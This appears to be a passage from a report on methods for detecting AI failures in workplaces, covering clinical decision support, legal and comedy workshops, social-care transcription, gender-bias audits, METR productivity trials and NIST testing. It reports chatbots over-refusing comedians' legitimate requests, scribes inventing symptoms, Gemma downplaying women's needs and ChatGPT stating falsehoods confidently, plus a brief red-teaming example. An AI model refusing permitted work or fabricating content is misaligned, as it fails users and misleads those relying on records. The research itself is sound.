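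The working group also described a failure unrelated to the quality of the assistant's writing. Some other automated systems that LargeCo launched had led to redundancy consultations, and one member said the company had learned from this that it started talking to staff too late about the effects on their jobs. By the end of the research, the company was considering dropping the writing assistant because of low returns and weak enthusiasm. Leaders had suggested that staff could use it to produce essential documents in half a day, but only a small group of users had saved time.

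The incomplete cycle is useful evidence about how an employer can block a study. But nobody redesigned the work around the assistant and tried again, so the researchers could not find out whether better planning would have saved it.

### When researchers have a stake in the result

The main objection to action research is that the researchers alter what they are studying and want the change to succeed. Two reviews of the first version of AI Consult show why this matters. Penda's quality team examined 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 cases and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

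If 7.8% of the cases that Penda could draw on had contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including none of them. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, although they also looked at different periods. The doctors may have been too strict. When researchers rechecked the 37 cases that the doctors had called major concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved something the model had failed to correct rather than a new danger it had introduced. If only those 37 cases are counted, a random sample of 100 would have had about an 8% chance of including none.

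In the larger review, clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part but, by the researchers' calculation, acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. The review was not fully independent, because Penda had recruited the panel and some Penda staff were among the authors. Even so, the authors published results less favourable than Penda's own.

Users' opinions are a weaker check. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated during the rollout of the second version, but they rated only one response in eight. In the NPR report that Michigan Public republished, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect, says its recommendations are helpful about half the time.

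A comparison group can show whether a change had an effect, but not necessarily which part of the change caused it. In Penda's rollout, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues treat the difference as evidence for coaching and incentives. But Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then, and the two estimates are imprecise enough that some of the difference could be chance. Penda could have separated the causes by giving every clinic the faster tool and starting the coaching at different times.

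Researchers with a stake in the result can also limit their own influence by choosing the main measure in advance, giving the assessment to outsiders who don't know which group had the tool, and letting an independent board review safety. The later trial had all three safeguards, which mattered because two of its authors held stock options in Penda. Penda's own study had blinded raters and random assignment, but OpenAI funded it, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

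These safeguards matter most for claims that a change worked. Penda and OpenAI had little reason to invent the slow responses, the repeated pop-ups or the advice that came too late, so their reports of these failures are more credible than their estimates of the tool's benefits. They may still have missed or left out other failures, especially any that clinicians were reluctant to mention to the managers who ranked them.

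## Co-design workshops

Penda Health discovered some of the problems with its alerts while clinicians were treating patients. In a co-design workshop, professionals and designers spend a few hours trying to anticipate such problems.

### Union projects in Scandinavia

Co-design grew out of trade union projects in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s. Many workers feared that managers would use computers to take over their skills and decisions. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the systems that employers planned to introduce. The project contributed to agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a say in them.

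In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on software for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers could not easily describe how they would use equipment that did not exist yet, so the researchers built mock-ups from materials such as cardboard and plywood, and the typographers acted out their work with them. Acting out a job can reveal tacit knowledge that people would leave out of a written list of requirements.

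This tradition became known as participatory design. Its central principle is that the people who will work with a system should share power over it, including the power to object to it altogether. Co-design is a looser term for designers and users creating something together. It leaves open who makes the final decision, so a company can hold a co-design workshop and ignore the results. In two of the workshops below, for example, lawyers and comedians gave opinions on chatbots, but the developers had no obligation to act on those opinions.

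### The parts of a session

Most sessions start from realistic cases, because people find it easier to judge a particular answer than to state a general rule. In August 2023, Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked 20 legal experts when a chatbot should give legal advice to the public (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, 2024). Twelve were practising attorneys, and the others were law faculty, students and a researcher. The team collected 33 cases from a Reddit forum for legal questions and from the practice of one of its members, an attorney. In one case, someone whom police had questioned about a crime they had not committed wanted to know whether a court would accept the results of a lie detector test.

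The experts met online in seven small groups. Each group received 20 randomly chosen cases and seven types of response, ranging from a refusal to a recommendation of specific action. Working alone for the first 10 to 15 minutes, the experts picked a few cases, chose or wrote a suitable response to each, and listed the factors behind their choice. They then spent 30 to 35 minutes comparing their reasons. Each session produced a shared document and a transcript, which the researchers coded.

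Cards can introduce a wider range of problems than a few cases can. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka describe 11 cards they made for staff in health and social care who work with machine learning. They designed the cards for tools that predict or classify, such as one that picks out patients for preventive care, not for chatbots. Each card names and defines a problem, such as "Disrupted Workflows" or "Additional Labor". The back has an example from a care service and questions for discussion.

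Storyboards show a system in use as a sequence of drawings. For an AI scribe, the drawings might show the consultation, the draft letter, the doctor checking it, and the patient reading the letter at home. Participants can point to the step where they expect trouble.

Organisers can also hold a series of sessions. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes 19 online workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held with nine mental health experts.

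### Failures that professionals anticipate

The legal experts identified 25 factors that should affect a chatbot's answer. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user | Location, access to resources, reliability of their account, ability to act on the advice |
| The question | Existing contracts, other people involved, what is at stake, criminal or civil law |
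| The AI system | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias |
| The impact | Effects on the user and on others |

Several of these factors came from knowledge of how law differs from other professions. One expert observed that people can act on legal advice immediately, for example by firing an employee, whereas medical treatment usually requires another professional. Others pointed out that a chatbot conversation lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer, so a prosecutor might obtain a confession typed into the chatbot. A tester who checked only whether the chatbot stated the law correctly would miss both problems.

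The experts agreed less about what the chatbot should say. Most accepted legal information but had reservations about legal opinion. By this standard, a chatbot could state that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington state, but should not tell a user whether falling asleep in a parked car after drinking would count. Some experts opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions, while others wanted them to help people who lacked access to information. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not explain how each factor should change the answer. For example, a developer would learn from it that location matters, but not whether the chatbot should refuse, ask for the location or give a general answer when the user has not stated it.

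The groups' most discussed idea was that a chatbot should ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Later evidence suggests that they had identified a real weakness. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own field. In all three fields, they found that chatbots had failed to ask for essential facts. For example, some did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only the injuries that seem most serious to them, such as broken bones.

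The later review also shows that follow-up questions can be risky. One chatbot asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas, and the attorney objected because nothing protected the answers. Two experts in the 2023 workshops had given a similar warning about confidentiality.

The lawyers in the workshops wanted models to give information rather than advice, but they had no power over what companies built, and their preference did not become the norm among developers. Escher and colleagues tested 23 models on situations from court cases about people who had practised law without a licence. An automated classifier labelled 58.4% of the responses as containing legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. In 2023, Anthropic's constitution, the written principles for its models, favoured responses that avoided the impression of specific legal advice. The 2026 version dropped that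 principle.

In the care workshops, participants learned mostly from colleagues in other jobs. Reinmund and colleagues tried the cards with ten people at an adult social services department in the east of England and 16 at a primary care network in the south-west. Participants passed the cards around, discussed how each problem might affect their own project, and placed the cards on a grid of likelihood and severity. A data analyst had never considered that social workers were already swamped with reports and that a new tool might add more. At the primary care network, a man involved in deploying a tool had never before sat down with the clinical team that used it, and their criticism surprised him. The clinicians already knew about these failures, and the workshop let them tell someone who might be able to act.

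The social services staff then planned remedies by choosing from a ready-made list of countermeasures. A few liked having some of the thinking done for them, but most found the list too prescriptive. The department's director said it "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking", but had preferred the ready-made problems on the cards to starting with a blank sheet of paper. The director's reactions may have differed because similar problems occur in many organisations, while a workable remedy depends on local staff, budgets and partners.

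The researchers revised the method so that participants sketch eight ideas in eight minutes before they see the list, but they have not yet tried this version in a workshop. The planning stage seems worth keeping. The primary care network ran out of time for it, and one participant said the cards alone had left everyone "riled up". At the social services department, two participants later reported discussing the countermeasures in other meetings. This is better evidence of usefulness than enjoyment on the day, although nobody measured whether the tools or the care improved.

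### Disagreement about what a good answer is

Workshops can also show where a profession's standards conflict with a developer's. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held three-hour sessions with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians wrote alone with a chatbot for about 45 minutes, completed surveys and then talked as a group for an hour. One participant compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The chatbots scored an average of 54.6 out of 100 on an index of support for creative work, on which 50 is mediocre.

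Many participants objected to the safety filters. One comedian whose act includes dark humour said the chatbot stopped producing material, apparently because it took the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent. Another asked for a monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion instead. A third found that the chatbot would write a monologue from the perspective of a white man.

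A developer might count the first two refusals as successes, because a chatbot can't reliably tell a comedian from someone in distress or someone who wants racist jokes. The comedians saw them as failures that made the tool less useful to performers from minorities. The workshop shows that the two standards conflict, but a developer still has to decide which should prevail and for whom. Developers have since replaced these 2023 models, so current ones may refuse different requests.

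Professionals also disagree among themselves. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) brought together 23 people from journalism for a day to discuss how to test AI for newsrooms. Groups of three or four discussed uses such as summarising and fact-checking, and values such as accuracy and transparency. Participants cared about length and how engaging a summary was if readers would see it, but cared more about bias and whether it named its sources if a reporter would use it for research.

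Even accuracy meant different things in different contexts. Participants thought that a tool for internal use could be less accurate than one whose output goes to readers, and noted that publishing quickly can leave less time for checking. Several groups asked who should count as an expert in defining the right answer, and mentioned editors, lawyers and the audience. Some participants wanted a shared benchmark for the industry, but many preferred a guide that would help each newsroom write its own tests. The researchers then built a prototype of such a guide.

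### Habits, time and real stakes

Workshops are much weaker at revealing habits that staff no longer notice. In a pilot of the care cards, participants began by drawing how staff used the tool in practice. The researchers later dropped this exercise to leave more time for discussing problems. This was reasonable for a short session, but it removed the part most likely to reveal differences between how staff describe their work and how they do it. Even a drawing might not have been enough, since the nurses in Thailand who discouraged patients from having an eye test might have left that out of a drawing for their managers.

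Participants also can't observe slow changes in an afternoon workshop. They may predict some, such as staff checking letters less carefully after months without an error, but they have no reason to expect others, such as the extra evening work at the US technology company.

Workshops also lack real stakes. The comedians did not perform their material during the session, so they could not learn which jokes would fail in front of an audience. The legal experts did not have to answer to a client for the responses they approved. Someone who recommends in a workshop that staff verify every source may skip the check when a deadline is close.

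The choice of participants can make these gaps worse. Five of the 23 people at the journalism workshop worked in academia, and only three had the title of reporter. Editors, strategists and engineers may know a newsroom's standards well but see less of what reporters do under pressure. At the primary care network, Reinmund and colleagues interviewed only two participants after the workshop, and neither was a frontline health professional.

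### Chosen cases and polite agreement

The organisers' choice of cases strongly influences what participants discuss. Questions from a public legal forum cover only problems that people recognised as legal and were willing to post, so they leave out people such as a tenant who does not know that a deadline exists. Cheong and colleagues deliberately varied the users' aims and the possible harm, and let the experts choose which cases to work on. However, 19 of the 20 experts worked on two cases each and the other on four, giving 42 judgements spread over 33 cases. Experts who preferred different responses may have disagreed or may have been looking at different problems.

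Facilitators' questions can have the same effect. Mirowski and colleagues expected comedians to complain about stereotypes, bland writing, censorship and missing context, prepared questions on these subjects, and heard all four complaints. They acknowledge that such questions can bias the answers. The complaints still deserve some weight, because the researchers had recruited people who were relatively open to AI, and because participants described particular refusals and failed attempts, which is much stronger evidence than agreement with a general statement that chatbots are bland.

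Facilitators can reduce this influence by first asking participants what happened, and naming problems only afterwards. They can also ask participants to bring a recent case of their own, and can themselves include some cases in which the system did well. Examples from other fields may also help, as care staff said these prompted them to think beyond their own service.

Polite agreement is harder to detect because it looks much like sincere agreement. Junior staff may wait to hear what a senior colleague thinks, and guests may not want to criticise their hosts. In both the legal and journalism workshops, participants therefore wrote down their views before talking. If someone's note differs from what they later say, the facilitator can ask whether an argument persuaded them.

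Participants also need to feel safe enough to disagree. The journalism workshop made no audio recordings, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure policies. As a result, the findings rest on what six note-takers thought worth writing down, and nobody can check the exact words. Some of the comedians asked the facilitators whether they were on the side of the AI or the comedians. The facilitators disclosed that they worked for Google DeepMind and said they wanted criticism, but some participants may still have softened their remarks, or sharpened them for an industry audience.

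A manager's presence can both help and hinder. Social services staff were glad that their director heard about the practical difficulties, and he learned that sharing data would be more complex than he had realised. But nobody knows what the staff would have said without him in the room. Organisers could meet frontline staff first and bring an anonymous list of their concerns to the joint session.

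Finally, participants may use the same word to mean different things. When the social services staff rated how severe each problem was, some were thinking of the project's success and others of the organisation's reputation. Reinmund and colleagues recommend agreeing on a graded scale in advance. A facilitator could also have each person write down a score and a reason before anyone places the card, and keep the dissenting scores in the record.

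## What one method found and another missed

Even a well-run workshop will miss some failures because nobody in the room has the evidence that would reveal them. Every other method has gaps of this kind too. For example, two studies of AI in British social care examined what it writes about people who need care, and each found a serious failure that the other could not have found.

### AI-written records in social care

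Social workers write up their visits and meetings, and councils rely on these records when they decide what care someone gets. Many councils have introduced AI transcription tools for social workers, similar to the AI scribes doctors use. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a report on these tools. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. The interviews covered 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article by one of the Institute's associate directors (Parker, 2026).

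Most of the social workers liked the AI transcription tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and others saved two or three minutes here and there. But in CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the researcher Oliver Bruff explains that even enthusiasts had seen errors. One social worker's draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker deleted the passage before the record went onto the council's system. Other drafts named the wrong people, or gave more attention to the weather or a pet than to intense arguments between a child's parents.

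The interviews also suggest how such errors get into official records. Councils make social workers responsible for checking the drafts, but staff have very different ideas of what a check involves. Some read line by line and take so long that they save no time. Others skim for a couple of minutes, then paste the text into the system. Nobody Bruff's team interviewed thought their own records contained uncorrected errors, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records.

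Bruff says it is hard to know how often this happens, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. This measure can make poor checking look like a benefit, since a social worker who skims a draft saves more time than one who reads it properly.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports an audit in which no social workers took part. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) used real descriptions of 617 older people from a London council's files. Rickman had the language model Llama 3 copy each description, changing only the person's gender, so an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an otherwise identical Mr Smith. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Rickman left out descriptions that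 would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as a baseline. Of the two newer ones, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in its choice of words or themes. Google's Gemma did, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

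In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same notes were about a woman, it described her as independent despite her limitations and able to manage her personal care. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), Rickman warns that social workers who rely on such summaries may give women less care than men with the same needs. The audit did not test whether this happens. LSE also says it is unclear which models councils use, and developers have since replaced both of the newer models Rickman tested.

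### Why neither study could replace the other

A social worker who checks the summary about the woman against her own notes may find nothing false in it. The bias lies in how that summary differs from the one Gemma would have written about a man with the same needs, which the social worker can't see because only the audit generates it.

Comparing real clients would not solve the problem, because the men and women on a social worker's list differ in health as well as gender. The differences in wording are also too small to notice in passing. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, Gemma used "complex" about 4.5 times per 100 summaries for men and 2.8 for women. Even if clients' needs were identical, a social worker who kept a tally would have to read roughly 2,000 summaries for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Parker similarly argues that a low but persistent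 bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake.

The audit had gaps too. Rickman gave the models tidy written text of 200 to 500 words, whereas transcription tools start from speech. The audit therefore could not detect a misheard name, or a child who says less because the recorder reminds them of a police interview. It also could not show that one social worker checks a draft for an hour and another for two minutes.

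Rickman's results could have reassured a council about invented content. A search for 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original notes found only 18 cases, or about one for every 1,600 summaries. The social workers' stories suggest a bigger problem, but they don't contradict this result. The tools discussed in the interviews worked from recordings and may have used different models, and an invention can do harm without including any of the 54 terms. To measure its own rate, a council could have staff act out conversations with known content, run the recordings through its tool, and count the inventions in both the drafts and the versions staff approve.

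The two failures also need different remedies. A council could respond to the interviews by setting a standard for checking and giving staff time to meet it. Better checking would do little about Gemma's bias, because the person who checks still sees one summary at a time. The council would instead need to test tools for bias and buy one that passes.

### What developers believed about their own speed

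People have the same difficulty with judgements about their own work when these depend on a comparison they cannot make. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed this in a trial with 16 experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked them to list real tasks from software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. They measured the effect as:

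change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before the study, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced that time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

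The 19% figure comes from the programmers' own records of how long each task took, so they were not simply bad at keeping time. But they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment supplied that comparison across many tasks, much as the copies with the gender changed supplied it for each set of notes.

The trial was less useful for explaining the slowdown. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand and examined 21 possible causes, including the size of the projects and the programmers' limited experience with some AI tools. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the other ten.

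These results are out of date as a guide to how AI affects programmers' speed, because the tools came from the first half of 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, which used newer tools and included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

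METR considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to record how long a task had taken.

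METR learned much of this by asking the programmers. Asking people is a poor way to measure the size of an effect, but it can reveal why a careful measurement has gone wrong. Programmers who misjudged AI's effect on their speed could still explain accurately which tasks they had kept out of the experiment. Without their explanations, the 4% figure would have looked like evidence that newer tools barely help.

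Surveys can also cover changes that a timed task leaves out. For example, AI might let a researcher quickly build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little value to the project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

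There are several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. An employer could still use a survey like this to learn which teams use AI most and what for, then measure the effect in a few of those teams.

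### Failures that draw no complaint

Companies that run chatbots often watch for complaints, corrections and signs of frustration. Potts and Sudhof (2026) report in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that these signals miss most failures. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

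In the most common type, the user left abruptly. In another, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and neither the user nor ChatGPT pointed this out. In a third, ChatGPT confidently stated something false and the user accepted it. Participants in the Bean trial who trusted a wrong diagnosis would have produced transcripts of this third type.

Complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. A company that prioritised fixes by counting complaints would therefore tend to favour programmers. It might neglect the people most likely to be misled, who ask about subjects they can't check.

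The 79% figure needs some caution. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof counted only longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. The labels also came from AI systems. A second model's labels matched Claude's in 94% of cases, but for this comparison both models worked from the same summary of signals in each conversation. When both read the transcripts directly, their labels matched in 86% of cases. Neither model could check its labels with the users, and someone who leaves after one answer may be disappointed or may have got what they wanted.

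When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single requests, failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is weak evidence about today's users, because nobody read the new answers and so nobody could have complained about them.

Asking users about each conversation can reveal failures that satisfaction ratings miss. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 university students used a browser extension to submit their ChatGPT conversations, with a note on what they had wanted and how it had gone. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but by their own accounts 23.1% of the tasks had failed. A company that collected only the ratings would have thought its product was doing well. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

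But users can describe only the failures they notice. The psychologists who reviewed therapy chatbots for Iftikhar and colleagues objected to replies that a distressed client might have accepted as normal. To catch such failures, a company needs an expert to read a sample of conversations in which the user seemed content.

### Several methods on the same system

The comparisons so far mix differences in method with differences in systems, people and dates. The social care interviews and the LSE audit, for example, probably covered different models. Researchers can separate these influences by applying several methods to the same system.

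The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to test applications on the same tasks at three levels. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out these levels: model testing, which checks whether an application can do what its maker claims, then red teaming, and finally field testing with ordinary users. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, and describe three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

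The TV scenario shows what each level of testing might add. An application has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a company's chatbot might have to discuss a product without revealing confidential plans. A model test could check whether the application declines when asked directly how the series ends. A red teamer could pretend to be a scriptwriter. An ordinary viewer might ask why an actor left the cast and accidentally learn that the character dies. If the viewer's question alone exposed the failure, the developer would know that the first two tests had missed it, because all three used the same application and task.

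NIST (2025) concludes from the pilot that all three levels can supply both trained annotators' judgements and testers' own opinions. It combines these in "measurement trees", in which separate results feed into broader scores. The separate results remain useful because a good overall score could hide that an application passed every model test and then failed with ordinary users. The pilot is also a limited guide to workplace use, because planning a meal or chatting about television involves no colleagues, no employer and little at stake.

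Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). They compare the evidence on AI with the evidence on a medicine. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, as laboratory results do for a drug. Pilots, red teaming and incident reports are like doctors' accounts of individual cases. They think AI largely lacks an equivalent of epidemiology, meaning evidence from many workplaces over time about who uses AI, how, and with what consequences.

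Schwartz and Waters argue that benchmark designers treat differences between users as noise to remove, when these differences often decide whether a system succeeds. They call this variety "user entropy". Their proposed forum would give commercial AI systems and realistic tasks to large online panels, and ask participants to describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the tools. It would then turn the results into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience, which organisations could compare.

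This would help with fieldwork, where researchers at different sites rarely record their findings in the same form. But FRAME is a proposal, and its panel members would do set tasks away from their workplaces. Its comparison with medicine obscures this gap, because epidemiologists study people in the places where they fall ill. The forum would also need data from workplaces to answer one of its own example questions, whether a tool makes extra work for staff.

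### Laboratory tests, field tests and different evaluators

Researchers have argued for decades about whether testing the usability of ordinary software outside the laboratory is worth the effort. In 2004, Jesper Kjeldskov and colleagues in Denmark compared two tests of a mobile patient record system for nurses. Six people used it in a laboratory that imitated a hospital ward, and six in a real ward. The field test added very little, and the paper, *Is It Worth the Hassle?*, concluded that a laboratory could reveal much the same problems if it recreated the main features of the workplace.

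Two years later, Christian Monrad Nielsen and colleagues, another Danish group, published a reply called *It's Worth the Hassle!* They had tested a different mobile system, using the same method in the laboratory and in the field. They found significantly more problems in the field, including some with mental workload that did not appear in the laboratory.

Both results can be right, because a test can reveal a failure only if it includes the conditions that cause it, and those conditions vary from system to system. A mock clinic can include noise and interruptions, but it can't reproduce months of routine work.

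The people who analyse a test also influence what it finds. In 1998, Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, Morten Hertzum and Bonnie John had four evaluators watch the same videotapes of four people using a program. Together, the evaluators listed 93 problems. All four found only 20% of them, and 46% appeared on just one evaluator's list. Hertzum and Jacobsen called this the evaluator effect. In a 2001 review of 11 studies, they measured it for each pair of evaluators as:

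agreement = problems that both found / problems that at least one found

If one evaluator finds ten problems and another finds eight, with six in common, they have found 12 different problems and their agreement is 50%. Across the 11 studies, average agreement ranged from 5% to 65%. Teams also differ. When Rolf Molich and colleagues had nine teams test the email service Hotmail, 75% of the 310 problems appeared in only one team's report.

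Differences between teams using the same method complicate any comparison of methods. Suppose a hospital runs a workshop and a red-teaming exercise on the same AI scribe, and the two lists of failures barely overlap. The difference may come from the methods, but two workshops with different facilitators might have produced lists that differed just as much. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital would need at least two independent teams for each method. A hospital that only wants a longer list of failures can take advantage of these differences by having a second person analyse the sessions it has already recorded.

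The two social care studies differ too much for an evaluator effect to explain the gap. Another interviewer might have heard about different errors, but no interviewer could have found Gemma's bias by asking people who saw only one summary at a time.

### How many sessions does it take?

Chance also determines what a study finds, and a simple formula shows how much. Let p be the probability that one session reveals a particular failure. The probability that a session misses it is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent sessions all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore:

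chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer popularised this model in 1993. In the projects they examined, a single user or evaluator found an average of 31% of the known usability problems. This figure is the basis of the advice that five users are enough for a usability test.

| Chance that one session reveals the failure (p) | Chance of finding it in five sessions | Sessions needed for an 80% chance |
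|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 32 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 161 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

The advice works for a confusing button that troubles one user in three, but not for an error that affects one consultation in 100, which a busy clinic could still produce every few days. Even if 50 sessions reveal no failure, the chance of a session revealing one could still be almost 6%, because at that rate 50 sessions would reveal none about one time in 20.

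The formula assumes that p is the same in every session and that sessions are independent, and workplaces often violate both assumptions. Suppose a scribe fails only with a letter template that one clinic in five uses. A researcher who watches 100 consultations at one clinic has at most a 20% chance of seeing the failure. Watching 20 consultations at each of five clinics would give a chance of up to 67%. Long observation in one place helps researchers understand a failure there, but spreading the same hours over several sites usually uncovers more failures.

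Average detection rates can also mislead. If a tool has equal numbers of common and rare failures, and one session has a 60% chance of revealing each common failure and a 2% chance of revealing each rare one, the average chance is 31%. If every failure had that average chance, five sessions would reveal about 84% of them. The actual figure would be about 54%, because the sessions would reveal about 99% of the common failures but only 10% of the rare ones, which may include the most dangerous.

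p depends on both how often the failure occurs and how often the observer notices it. If a scribe leaves out a prescription in 10% of consultations and the observer notices half of these omissions, p is 0.05. Training the observer to notice all of them would reduce the number of sessions needed for an 80% chance of catching at least one from 32 to 16.

If the setting cannot produce or reveal the failure, more sessions won't find it and will only waste money. A social worker looking for gender bias in single summaries was in this position, and a researcher using Rickman's method to look for careless checking would be too. Both would need to change their method. Before paying for another round, a team that has found nothing should ask whether its method could have found the failure.

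### Matching the method to the failure

The table below describes each method in its usual form. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by combining methods, for example by adding interviews to a trial.

| Method | Well placed to find | Badly placed to find |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Known errors in output, and whether a new model makes fewer of them | Failures that depend on what a user leaves out, or on what happens to the answer |
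| Audit with matched pairs | Bias between groups that no single output reveals | Whether staff notice the bias, and whether it changes a decision |
| Red teaming | Dangerous answers that need a rare or hostile request | How often ordinary users get such answers, and what busy staff overlook |
| Randomised trial | The size of an effect that people misjudge, such as time saved | The cause of the effect, and effects on people or tasks that stay out of the trial |
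| Interviews and surveys | Near misses, motives, and reasons for avoiding a tool | Errors that nobody noticed, and the true size of a gain |
| Analysis of chat logs | Patterns across thousands of conversations, including those without complaints | What the user needed, and what they did after the chat |
| Action research | Failures that appear only once the work changes, including side effects of a remedy | Which part of a change made the difference, and mistakes that staff hide from managers |
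| Ethnographic embedding | Workarounds, unrecorded extra work and slow changes in habit | Rare failures, small statistical biases, and how common a failure is elsewhere |
| Co-design workshop | Conflicts over what a good answer is, and problems known to only some of the staff | Habits that nobody notices, and behaviour under pressure |

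## Turning findings into specifications

Suppose a council learns from interviews that its AI transcription tool sometimes invents symptoms. The supplier can't build or test anything from that finding alone. It needs a specification, which states the required behaviour precisely enough to do both. Turning interviews into a specification takes several steps, and people leave something out at each one.

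### From an incident to a test

The work starts with a record of what the AI system produced, what information it had, which version was running, who noticed the problem and what happened next. Someone then has to describe the failure mode so that the description covers similar incidents. If an AI scribe leaves a repeat prescription for migraine tablets out of a letter, "the letter omits something the patient has to do" is a more useful description than one that mentions migraine, which would not cover the same omission for asthma, or "the letter is incomplete", which is too broad to test for.

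Next, the team states the required behaviour, for example that the letter must list every action the doctor asked the patient to take. It writes test cases, decides how to judge each one, and sets a pass mark for the whole set. After release, the team monitors real use, because the test cases won't cover everything and suppliers update their models.

| Step | What it produces | What people tend to lose |
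|---|---|---|
| Recording the incident | An account with the input and output | Routine workarounds that staff no longer notice |
| Describing the failure mode | A pattern that covers similar incidents | The circumstances of the first one, such as a rushed clinic |
| Stating the required behaviour | A rule | The reasons for the rule, and the views of experts who disagreed with it |
| Writing tests and a pass mark | A score | Situations nobody thought to include, and differences in how much harm each error does |
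| Monitoring after release | Counts and alerts | Failures that nobody logs |

A team can limit these losses by keeping the original account with the rule, so anyone who later wants to change the rule can see why it exists.

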